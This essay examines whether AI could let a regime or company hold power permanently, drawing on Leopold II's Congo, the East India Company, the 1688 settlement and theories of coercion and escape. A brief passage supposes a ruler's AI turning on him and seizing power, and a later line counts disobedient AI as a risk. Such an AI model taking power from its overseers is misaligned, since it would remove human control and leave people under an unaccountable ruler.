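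Forethought considers it unlikely, though plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which means over $400 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach $512 trillion after nine doublings. That would take nine months if machines could build copies of themselves every month, but about nine years at the essay's estimate of one doubling a year, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. At that pace, governments would have ample time and strong reasons to step in. Forethought later judged the faster case more plausible, because better software could improve AI a great deal before the company began to build.

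All these scenarios depend on faster growth than any economy has achieved. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It judged such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but cautioned against high confidence, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

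Forethought also sets aside military responses. A country that saw a rival about to outgrow it permanently would have a reason to attack while it still could, so the years before a regime outgrew the world might be its most dangerous. A small economy with nuclear weapons could remain independent, so outgrowing the world would protect a regime from most foreign pressure without giving it control over every country.

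### Central control and economic decline

A regime that controls everything may also ruin its own economy. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that central control is good at scaling up known methods but bad at finding new ones. The Soviet Union sent the first satellite and the first person into space, but it fell behind in computing and collapsed as the computer revolution took off. It had concentrated its microelectronics industry in Zelenograd, a planned city near Moscow, whereas in Silicon Valley many companies tried different ideas and competed with each other.

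Frey draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners lack the local knowledge scattered among millions of people. Planners can manage a standard process, but they struggle when nobody knows which technology will succeed. If, for example, each funder has a 10% chance of backing a strange idea that turns out to be valuable, the chance that at least one of 20 independent funders backs it is 88%, compared with 10% for a single ministry.

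Frey's other examples strengthen the economic argument but weaken the political one. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving processes. Japan's economy then stalled when the most important advances moved to software. Western European countries that had grown quickly under coordinated, state-guided economies also struggled to adapt. None of these countries lost its system of government as a result. The Soviet Union's poor record in computing can't by itself explain its collapse, because it also had an enormous military budget, falling oil income in the 1980s and leaders who chose to loosen political control.

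China fits Frey's argument less easily. He argues that its leaders now direct credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates, and that provincial officials chase crude targets such as patent counts instead of experimenting. The security contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied did spur innovation, but the state was buying technology it already knew it wanted, whereas Frey is concerned with discoveries that nobody in government thinks to ask for.

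AI systems that do research could reduce the harm central control does to innovation in two ways. A regime could assign them to thousands of competing projects, reproducing some of the variety of a market without giving up control. It might also have so much research labour that waste mattered less. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. If central control wasted half of a tenfold acceleration, the regime would still advance five times as fast as before.

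But if copies of one model chose all the projects, the projects would be less varied than they looked, because every copy might reject the same good idea. Officials would also still decide which projects to fund and which discoveries were too dangerous to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, where a regime would still have to choose among a few expensive, uncertain projects.

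A regime that advances five times as fast as before will still fall behind a rival that advances ten times as fast. Economic decay is therefore most dangerous to a regime that has foreign competitors. A world state that stifled discovery would leave its people poorer than they could have been, but it would have no rival with a stronger economy to defeat it.

### New causes of failure

Running a state on AI would also create new weaknesses. One is that identical systems can fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A state whose army, police and power grid all ran on one AI model could lose all three to one bad update or successful attack. Using different models would limit the damage, but each would need its own engineers, and the people who controlled the models could become rivals, as mamluk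 commanders did.

AI also needs chips and electricity. Forethought notes that no country can produce advanced chips by itself without a massive short-term loss of productivity. If a regime lost access to imports and a tenth of its chips failed each year, half would be gone in less than seven years. Data centres, power stations and transmission lines are fixed targets. A regime could become less vulnerable by building its own supply chain, and one that controlled the whole world would have no foreign suppliers. Until then, a foreign embargo could weaken its army as well as its economy.

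A ruler who insists on making important decisions himself may be unable to keep up with events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, which would shorten the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. A ruler in such a crisis would risk a hasty mistake unless he delegated to AI, which would mean losing some control.

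The most serious new danger to the ruler is that his AI might turn on him. Each human guard or official he replaces with it leaves one fewer person who could stop it. If the AI took power, his regime would end, but his subjects would not be free. They might face an opponent that does not age and can preserve its aims by the same methods Finnveden and his co-authors describe.

To illustrate how these changes could add up, suppose a regime has a 4% yearly risk of falling to a coup or uprising, 1% from a failed succession, 0.5% from conquest and 0.5% from economic decline. These numbers are invented. The total is 6%, so the regime lasts about 17 years on average. If AI removes the first two risks, 1% remains and the average rises to 100 years. If shared faults and disobedient AI then add 1%, the average falls to 50 years. The regime would have to keep its total yearly risk below about 0.07%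 to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. AI could thus make a regime last much longer than any past dictatorship without making it nearly permanent.

### Self-inflicted collapse or a Silicon Goliath

Luke Kemp considers both a sudden end and a lasting tyranny, his "Silicon Goliath", plausible. According to Wismayer, he thinks the most likely future is "self-termination", in which global society causes its own collapse on an unprecedented scale. In this view, the world has become one interdependent system, while competition for power and growth keeps adding dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, climate change and AI.

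The warning signs Kemp emphasises are growing oligarchy, growing inequality and falling returns from extracting resources. These do not help much in choosing between the forecasts, because oligarchy and inequality would also increase on the way to a Silicon Goliath.

Watching how states cope with shocks would be more informative. If AI helped governments contain epidemics, restore electricity and settle disputes with less damage each time, a lasting tyranny would become more likely than collapse. If failures spread further because more services depended on the same few models and chip factories, Kemp's main forecast would look stronger. The number of competing powers also matters. Several well-matched states racing to build dangerous technology could destroy one another, whereas one state far ahead of the rest would have less need to take such risks. Both forecasts could also come true if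 a Silicon Goliath formed and then collapsed because of a fault in its own systems.

Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of global catastrophe might become the reason for creating a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. Giving one authority control of all advanced AI might prevent a reckless race between states, but it would also remove the foreign rivals that have helped bring down tyrannies.

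## Whether a secure ruler would still cause mass harm

Fear of losing power drove much of the killing described earlier, so a ruler no rival could remove might have less reason to be brutal. *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* notes that governments respond to threats from dissidents with coercion so consistently that political scientists call the pattern the "law of coercive responsiveness". If AI made a ruler impossible to overthrow, his critics would no longer threaten him, and he could safely leave them alone.

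AI wealth would also make generosity cheaper, as discussed earlier, and a simple formula shows how little goodwill might be enough. Suppose that doubling someone's consumption always does them the same amount of good, and that a ruler cares w times as much about his people's consumption as about his own. He will then give them this share of output:

w / (1 + w)

If w is 0.02, the people receive about 2% of output. In the earlier example, where a country produces 100 and its people consume 60, they would receive 2, and most of them would starve. If AI raised output to 3,000, the same ruler would give them 59, almost what they consume today. At that output, a ruler who cared a tenth as much about them as about himself would give them 273.

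80,000 Hours considers both parts of this argument plausible but not particularly compelling. One weakness is that, under the formula, the people get nothing if w is zero, however rich the country becomes.

### Whether secure leaders repress less

In *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (2014), Ritter tested the first part of the argument on all states between 1990 and 2004. Leaders who were more secure in office were less likely to use repression, but when they did, it was more severe.

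This only partly supports the hopeful argument. If security cut the yearly chance of repression from 40% to 20% but made repression three times as severe, the expected harm would rise by half. The study also can't show how a leader who was sure of keeping office would behave, because every leader in the data could still lose it.

A ruler may also be secure only because he represses his population. Zhukov (2023) argues that governments that defeat challengers through repression are likely to keep governing that way, because dismantling the police state could give a new challenger an opening. He also describes ways for a government to keep control with less killing, though these leave the population less free and the government less accountable. AI surveillance could have the same result, and a ruler who relied on it might kill very few people but always be too afraid of losing power to switch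 it off.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as close to a natural experiment, since the same man ruled two countries at once under very different constraints.

He explains the contrast by the size of the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler with 1,000 to spend and ten essential supporters can give each of them 100. If the ruler needed 100,000 supporters, each would get 0.01, so the ruler would do better to spend the money on roads or schools that all of them can use.

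Belgium had a parliament and elections, although only 137,000 of its nearly six million people could vote at the start of Leopold's reign. He regretted these limits on his power but worked within them. He backed a large public works programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment, and an 1889 law that banned employing children under twelve.

Leopold never went to the Congo, where he needed only the officers and soldiers he hired. His army, the Force Publique, paid its men low salaries and large commissions, and it enforced quotas for wild rubber by beating, maiming and killing people who fell short. Soldiers brought back severed hands as proof that they had killed rebels. Since more hands meant more pay, they also mutilated people who had not rebelled. The state's revenue from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to over 18 million in 1901.

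The damage from Leopold II's rule of the Congo has outlasted him by more than a century. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) found that exposure to his rubber concessions still makes people less educated, less healthy and poorer. Village chiefs inside the former concessions provide fewer public goods, though the villagers are more trusting and more willing to share income.

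Leopold's case is strong evidence that security does not stop a ruler from causing mass harm. The Congolese had no realistic means of removing a king who lived in Brussels and commanded the strongest army in central Africa. Much of the violence served to collect rubber, and he would have had that motive even if nobody had ever rebelled. He lost the colony because a foreign campaign, led by the journalist Edmund Morel, publicised the atrocities until the Belgian government took it from him.

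The comparison holds the ruler constant, but not the country. Leopold may have treated the Congolese worse because he was a racist, or because they were foreigners to him. Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out racism by adding to the comparison Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who ruled the country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also relied on a small group of supporters, and he stole so much that critics called his government a kleptocracy.

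By Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, however, Mobutu was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions. Both men relied on a small circle of supporters, so that can't explain the difference, but their sources of income might. Leopold's income from rubber depended on forcing every village to work, whereas Mobutu's income from copper and foreign aid did not. A ruler with an automated economy would be more like Mobutu in this respect.

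Accountability at home also did little for people in the colony, who had no vote in Belgium. Bueno de Mesquita considers Belgian government rule a significant improvement on Leopold's, but *Hour of reckoning for colonial crimes* quotes a Belgian expert report that found forced labour and systemic violence continued after the takeover.

### How many people died in the Congo

The best-known figure for the Free State's death toll is 10 million, which Adam Hochschild popularised in his 1998 book *King Leopold's Ghost*. Lowes and Montero repeat it as an estimate of deaths between 1880 and 1920, and Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. The evidence for it is weak, because it assumes that the population had halved by 1924, when the first census counted about 10 million people.

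The historian Jan Vansina, whose work Hochschild used, later withdrew the claim that the population fell by 50%. He concluded that one people, the Kuba, had declined by a quarter between 1900 and 1919, mainly because of disease. In 2020 the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson modelled several scenarios and estimated that the whole country lost between one and five million people. He considered the low end the most reasonable.

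These figures measure how far the population fell, not how many people died. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the depopulation to infertility caused by disease. Suppose a population of 10 million has annual birth and death rates of 4.5%. If the birth rate falls by a fifth and the death rate stays the same, the population will shrink by about 1.65 million in twenty years.

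Leopold's regime shares the blame for deaths from disease, because its soldiers carried infections between districts and its quotas took men away from growing food. Many of the victims died from the system's side effects, which Leopold could have reduced but did not.

### When rulers force people to work

An economic theory of slavery helps explain why Leopold used force instead of wages. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. If land is free, a peasant who can produce 10 on his own farm won't work for a landlord who pays less than 10, and the landlord earns nothing. If the law ties the peasant to the estate and he can live on 5, the landlord keeps the other 5. Russia's peasants were free before 1550. The state was then conquering empty land and needed to support a large class of military servants,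 and a century later the peasants were serfs.

When people become plentiful and land scarce, wages fall until a free worker costs hardly more than a serf. Domar writes that owning people then becomes "pointless", and that they go free "provided they stay poor".

Europe's experience after the Black Death fits this pattern less well. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts the historian Robert Brenner's objection that western and eastern Europe lost comparable shares of their people to the plague, yet serfdom declined in the west and intensified in the east. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) reconciles the two outcomes. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercing them more profitable. It can also give workers better options if they run away, for instance to a town, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only when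 the effect on prices is larger. *Was Domar Right?*, by Klein and Ogilvie, tested this on 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757 and found that more land per worker meant more coercion, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

AI would lower the value of human work, which should reduce coercion. But it would also leave workers with fewer alternatives, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, people with worse alternatives suffer more coercion. Employers in the model get effort by paying for results, and threats let them pay less. Threats save them more when they demand more effort, and they demand more from people with worse alternatives. If AI took over most office work years before robots could mine or build, forced labour might therefore increase in the remaining jobs before disappearing.

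Once machines could do everything, the economic case for forced labour would depend on whether they cost less than feeding a worker. Suppose it costs 5 a day to feed a person. If a machine does the same work for 8, forcing someone to do it saves the employer 3 a day. If the machine costs 2, forced labour loses him 3 a day, so he has no economic reason to enslave anyone, but he also has no reason to hire anyone at a wage that would buy food. People without property, public support or valuable skills would be worse off than Domar's poor peasants, who could at least live on what landowners paid them because the landowners still needed workers.

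Some coercion would remain even then. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an estimate of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide, 14% of them in sex work. A person who wants to dominate people may not accept a machine as a substitute.

### When settlers wanted land

Colonies whose settlers wanted land more than local labour are a rough precedent for a ruler who has no use for people's work. Britain began colonising Tasmania in 1803, using convicts as workers, and the settlers wanted pasture for sheep. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island at the time. By the mid-1830s violence and disease had left about 200, whom the government moved to a smaller island. Only 47 of that group were alive in 1847. Other Aboriginal Tasmanians survived elsewhere and have descendants today.

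In 1904, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops in German South West Africa, now Namibia, to drive out or kill the Herero people, who had rebelled. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed destroying them, partly because the colony needed them as herders and labourers. The German government cancelled Trotha's order after about two months. The army then put survivors in forced-labour camps, where thousands died even though the value of their work gave some officials a reason to keep them alive.

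The historian Patrick Wolfe found a similar difference in American rules about ancestry. A child of an enslaved mother was a slave, whoever the father was, which gave slaveholders more workers. The rules for Native Americans tended to exclude people of mixed ancestry, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

These cases fit the earlier argument that conquest for land can be deadlier than conquest for labour, but they do not isolate the cause. Disease killed many people in both kinds of colony, and the settlers were often afraid of attack. In California, settlers both took Native land and forced Native people to work, and the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870.

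How far the danger applies to AI depends on how much the ruler wants the resources people use. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so feeding everyone by present methods could get in the way of an economy that needed land for power generation and factories. Better technology might make it possible to grow the same amount of food on far less land.

### What power does to people

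If security and automation removed a ruler's practical reasons for harming people, more would depend on his character. 80,000 Hours warns that a ruler who began with good intentions could drop them whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, because he would face no consequences.

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous experiment on this question and one of the least reliable. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to play guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days because some guards had become abusive. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the researchers had coached the guards. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

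Smaller experiments have also had mixed results. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at seeing things from another person's viewpoint. When asked to draw an E on their foreheads, 33% of them drew it so that it looked backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who had recalled being powerless. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated a different test from the same paper with about 3,000 people and found no effect.

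Experiments that give people real control over money are more relevant. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total. They did so more often when they had more followers and more options. Honest people took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

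That result suggests that power can change behaviour, although it comes from one team and from games played for small sums. Laboratory experiments can't show what decades of unchallenged rule would do to someone.

### Who wins struggles for power

Power may also attract people who were already dangerous, as David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, and think Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably qualified. Such people tend to want power more than others do and have fewer scruples about how they get it.

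Highly malevolent people can be rare in the population but much more common among rulers. If 1% of people are highly malevolent and each is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power, about 17% of those who seize it will be highly malevolent.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Those dictators never took personality tests, and knowing that a man killed millions makes it easy to diagnose him as a psychopath. Ruthless people also make poor allies, which may have kept many of them from power. A plotter who used AI would need fewer allies, so fewer people could notice what he was like and refuse to help.

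80,000 Hours mentions a more hopeful possibility that power goes to unusually competent people who took it reluctantly to stop a reckless AI race. Rivals would find it hard to tell such people from those who only claimed that motive.

### Cruelty, ideology and indifference

A cruel ruler wants people to suffer. Security would remove his fear of retaliation, and wealth would give him more means to harm them. Few people are this cruel, but one who held all the power would be enough to cause mass harm.

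An ideological ruler may mean well. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro wanted to help the poor, although Mao's programmes caused enormous hardship. Good advice from AI might have corrected Mao's mistakes about farming, if he had been willing to listen. Such advice would do less to change a ruler who understood the facts but believed that some group had no right to exist.

A ruler can cause mass harm through indifference, without hatred or a doctrine. Leopold built roads in the Congo only where they helped to move rubber, and Bueno de Mesquita finds that most autocrats seem just to loot the state. An indifferent ruler with machines would have no reason to hunt people down, but he might let a water supply fail because repairing it brought him nothing, or clear a valley for a power station without asking where its inhabitants would go. In the formula above, his w is zero. Indifference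 is probably the motive that AI would make most dangerous, because past rulers who cared nothing for their people often still needed their work.

### Benevolent rulers and the prevention of war

Some autocrats have governed well. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore from poverty to wealth, and Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy. Both faced outside pressure. Lee faced regular elections, although he also jailed opponents without trial, and Singapore depended on foreign investors and skilled workers. Deng sent troops against protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and they killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. This fits the argument from security, since the Communist Party's leaders believed their rule was at stake. Because both men were under pressure, we can't infer from their records how a ruler who needed nothing from anyone would behave.

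Concentrating power might also prevent other disasters. As 80,000 Hours points out, a single world power would have no other great power to fight. A single AI developer would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them build biological weapons.

Rummel estimated, in a disputed count, that governments killed several times as many people outside battle as died in battle, so a world without war could still be very violent. But mass killing has usually begun during or soon after civil wars and other upheavals, so a lasting peace might reduce mass killing as well as battle deaths. A future war could also be far worse than any in the past.

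The path to that peace is a more serious problem for the argument, because rivals might attack to stop one country from gaining permanent control, and might take more risks with unsafe AI to gain it first. 80,000 Hours thinks regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce these dangers without a single ruler. It is unsure whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

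### Comfort without a political voice

Under a generous ruler, most people might live better than the richest do now but still have no say in how they were governed. This would not be tyranny in the sense of mass killing, hunger or terror. Someone who judges societies only by how well people live could prefer it to the present, in which over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so they would gain comfort without losing a meaningful vote.

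Others would object even if people stayed comfortable. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes. 80,000 Hours adds that a narrow group of rulers would allow fewer ways of life and might never question its own values. If the Romans could have made their morality permanent, slavery would still be legal, and even a well-fed population could not abolish it.

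## How societies have escaped concentrated power

Past rulers also meant to keep their power permanently, but people still escaped it. They gained wider voting rights, resisted nonviolently, moved beyond a ruler's reach, played rival states off against one another, and bound rulers with enforceable laws. When all of that failed, war, plague or the breakdown of the state sometimes ended a ruler's power. Each of these escapes depended on conditions that AI could change.

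### Moving out of reach

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that states first formed where people could not leave. He compared farming villages in the Amazon basin with villages on the coast of Peru. In the Amazon, a village that lost a war could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before, so the winners had no way to rule it. The Peruvian villages lay in 78 short, narrow valleys, with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on both sides. As their numbers grew, they ran out of good land and began to fight over it. A defeated village had nowhere to go, and if the winners let it stay, it had to pay tribute. Conquest merged villages into chiefdoms, chiefdoms into kingdoms, and eventually kingdoms into the Inca empire.

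A ruler can take less from people who are able to leave. Suppose a family grows 10 sacks of grain a year and could grow 8 elsewhere. If moving costs nothing, a ruler who demands more than 2 will lose them. If the only alternative is desert, he can take everything except what they need to survive.

Later research supports part of the theory. *The Origins of States* summarises work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who measured how much more productive each area of land was than its surroundings. They found that early states were more likely to form where the difference was large. *Historical Government* (Heldring 2025) describes a study of ancient Egypt which found that political stability rose when bad weather outside the Nile valley made the valley harder to leave.

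The evidence is weaker for Carneiro's claim that conquest created the first states. In *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016) examined 166 societies. Most of the 72 with no authority above the local community fought for plunder, and only one fought to subjugate other people or their territory, compared with nine of the 11 most centralised societies. Zinkina and her co-authors conclude that conquest was mainly a result of political centralisation. The contrast is partly due to how the societies were classified, because a village that had subjugated its neighbours would no longer count as an independent community. The paper's stronger counterexample is the New Guinea Highlands, where farmers lived in crowded, hemmed-in territory for thousands of years without forming a state.

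People who cannot leave also have more reason to cooperate. Among the stateless societies in Schönholzer and François's data, 76% of those that were hemmed in had public goods such as irrigation or food stores, compared with 20% of the others. So people seem to be easier to organise when they cannot leave, whether they or a ruler benefit.

The political scientist James Scott described how people escaped state rule for about two thousand years by moving to the highlands that stretch from Vietnam to north-eastern India. He called this region Zomia, and it is about the size of Europe. Kingdoms in the valleys needed people to grow rice, pay taxes and fight, but their officials and soldiers struggled to reach the hills. People who fled there moved their fields often and planted root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or seize. Mises Daily's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2010)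 quotes Scott's summary of the effect on rulers: "the more a state pressed its subjects, the fewer subjects it had".

Scott's critics think he attributed too much to flight from the state. Sadan (2010), who studied the Jinghpaw language of northern Burma, found no evidence for Scott's suggestion that its speakers had given up writing to avoid the state. Delalande (2013), in *Zomia, Land Without State*, cites the historian Victor Lieberman's point that hill communities had violence and inequality of their own. But Sadan accepts that people did flee the lowlands, which is the part of Scott's account that matters here.

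Scott thought this refuge had largely closed after 1945, as governments acquired all-weather roads, aircraft and telephones. AI would close it further, since governments could use drones and automated analysis of satellite images to watch remote areas without stationing troops in every valley.

Flight also protected those who stayed, because a ruler who drove too many people away ran short of workers. East Germany lost about 2.7 million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and built the Berlin Wall to stop the loss. A government with machines to do its work could let the same people leave with little harm to itself. AI could therefore weaken the people who stayed even if the border remained open.

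### Rival states

Almost all land now belongs to some state, so people who leave one country need another to take them in. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, argues that Europe was unusual in giving people a choice of states. In many other parts of the world, including China, one large empire tended to follow another, but Rome was the only empire to unite Western Europe, as a review for the Cato Institute notes.

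Scheidel credits this division with much of Europe's later freedom and growth. Kings at war with their neighbours needed money, so they bargained with nobles, towns and assemblies. People who displeased one ruler could try another. Portugal turned Columbus down, but he eventually found support in Spain. In China, by contrast, a single court could end the ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, at least 150,000 Protestants left and took their skills to England, the Netherlands and Prussia, some of which were his enemies.

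The timing is a problem for this theory. The western Roman empire ended in 476, and *The Great Escape* (Turchin, 2020) places the start of Europe's rapid development around 1500. If division took a thousand years to produce that development, it can't have been enough by itself. India was also divided for long periods without an industrial revolution. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as those of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead largely because of accessible coal and resources from the Americas.

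Europe's division into competing states also did great harm. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed millions of people in central Europe, and European states conquered and enslaved people on other continents. For centuries, this division brought many Europeans little freedom. Russia, which competed with the other powers, kept serfdom until 1861.

Rival states would still check one another's power with advanced AI, provided none outgrew the rest. An essay by Reddy compares a lead in AI with Britain's control of the undersea telegraph network. When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables and forced German messages onto routes it could monitor or block. Britain's advantage shrank as other countries built their own routes and adopted radio. Countries could likewise build their own AI or buy it from several suppliers. But they had decades to find substitutes for British cables,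 and they might have much less time to catch up in AI.

Even if several AI powers survived, competition between them might not help their citizens as it once did. Louis XIV weakened France by driving out skilled people. A state that competed mainly through chips, energy and software would lose far less by doing the same. Rivalry could therefore prevent a world tyranny without stopping each state from treating its own people badly.

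### Binding the king after 1688

Rivalry between states also helped limit the English crown's power. In November 1688 the Dutch leader William of Orange, who wanted England's help against France, landed with about 15,000 soldiers. Many of King James II's officers deserted him, and he fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary and restricted their powers.

In a 1989 article, the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that these limits made the government stronger by making its promises believable. A king who answers to nobody can refuse to repay his debts, as Charles II did in 1672, when he stopped payment on more than £1 million. After 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had friends there. Parliament had also just helped to replace a king, so his successors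 had reason to take its threats seriously. From 1701, the law prevented the monarch from dismissing judges at will.

The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Lenders ordinarily charge more to a government that borrows so much so quickly, but North and Weingast found that the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

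A rough calculation relates those rates to trust. If a perfectly safe loan pays 3% and a lender sees a chance d of losing everything within the year, he needs an interest rate r such that:

(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1.03

A 10% chance of total loss requires a rate of about 14%, and a 3% chance requires about 6%.

Later researchers questioned whether the new rules caused the fall in the government's borrowing costs. Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in the returns on private land and loans, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and rose with wars and political unrest. David Stasavage linked lower costs to periods when the Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors, held power. If Stasavage is right, the rules reassured lenders mainly when people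 with an interest in enforcing them controlled Parliament.

These findings weaken the claim that a constitution quickly brought cheap credit. They do less to weaken the political claim that no later British monarch managed to rule without Parliament. The crown regularly needed new money. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the king from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the law that let officers punish mutiny lasted only about a year at a time. A king who ignored Parliament would soon have been unable to pay his soldiers and would have had no clear legal power to discipline them.

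The settlement came after decades of conflict, including civil wars that killed nearly 200,000 people in England between 1642 and 1651. It did little for people without a voice in Parliament. In 1698, for example, Parliament ended one company's monopoly on the African slave trade, which let private merchants expand the trade.

AI could remove what made rulers obey such laws, even though the text of the laws would stay the same. If a president's government earned its income from AI systems and his security forces relied on machines that obeyed him, he would not need an annual vote to grant him money or soldiers. The law would restrain him only if other people could still cut off something he needed.

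### How Parliament took over a company with an army

The East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600, is probably the closest precedent for a private firm with the power of a state. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect the region's taxes in 1765. By the early 1800s its army had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Parliament took control of it in stages:

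| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Parliament lends the company £1.4 million and sets rules for its government in India |
| 1784 | A government board begins to supervise its political and military decisions |
| 1813 | The company loses its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | It loses its China monopoly and has to stop trading |
| 1858 | The crown takes over its territory and army, after a large rebellion in 1857 |

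The process took 85 years, and the worst harm came before it began. Drought struck Bengal in 1769, and the company went on collecting taxes through the famine that followed. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the company, reported in 1772 that it had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed that a third of the people had died.

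Parliament was slow to restrain the East India Company, partly because many members owned shares in it. From 1767 the company also paid the government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a stake in its income from Bengal. News from India took about six months to reach London, which also slowed Parliament's response. The government gained the stronger bargaining position in 1772, when the company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter, and its directors and shareholders lived in Britain and were subject to its courts.

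Britain removed a rival to its own authority, but Indians exchanged one ruler they had not chosen for another. Famines continued under the crown.

An AI company today is in some ways easier to control than the East India Company was. It has no army, its staff and data centres are within reach of the police, and it needs outside electricity, chips and usually investors' money. But the government may come to depend on the company's systems, much as ministers came to depend on revenue from Bengal. The government could also have much less time to act. If AI made technological change ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might, a gradual government takeover of the company would have to be completed in eight or nine years to keep pace.

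### War, revolution, state failure and plague

In an earlier book, *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel argued that laws and negotiation have rarely taken much wealth from those at the top, and that nearly all large falls in inequality came from four kinds of disaster: revolutions, plagues, the failure of states, and wars that mobilised whole societies. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945, as the government controlled rents, wages and dividends while bombing destroyed capital. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the surviving workers in many regions could demand much higher wages.

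Inequality has also fallen without such a disaster. It fell considerably in England and Wales between 1871 and 1901, and it fell in much of Latin America in the early 2000s. But the economic historian Guido Alfani found no lasting reduction in inequality after the Italian plague of 1630, and east of the Elbe, landlords tightened serfdom despite the Black Death. Disasters changed people's bargaining power, but the outcome still depended on local institutions.

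Equalizing incomes also doesn't necessarily disperse power. The Russian revolution wiped out the fortunes of landowners and industrialists, then put more power in the hands of one party than the tsar had ever had.

If machines could fight and work, mass warfare and plague, two of Scheidel's levellers, would do much less to reduce inequality. Governments would not need mass armies, and a plague could halve the population without raising anyone's wages. Automated forces would also make revolution harder, though the state could still fail.

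### Did collapse improve ordinary lives?

Kemp thinks the end of a state has often been good for most of its people, because it freed them from taxes, forced labour and war. His evidence includes the heights of skeletons, which reflect how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. Wismayer reports that people in the regions Rome conquered had been growing taller before the conquest. By the end of the western empire, they were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if that trend had continued. Heights around the Mediterranean began to rise again only after Rome's decline.

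The eight centimetres are the difference between real people's heights and a projection that might have been wrong even if Rome had never existed. The bones are also poor evidence about people who died young during the collapse or were never born. Suppose 100 people share 100 units of food. Trade breaks down, 40 people die, and the remaining 60 produce 75 units. Each survivor has 25% more to eat, so their children may grow taller despite the deaths. Falling population, less crowded towns and the arrival of taller people from the north could all have raised average height after Rome fell.

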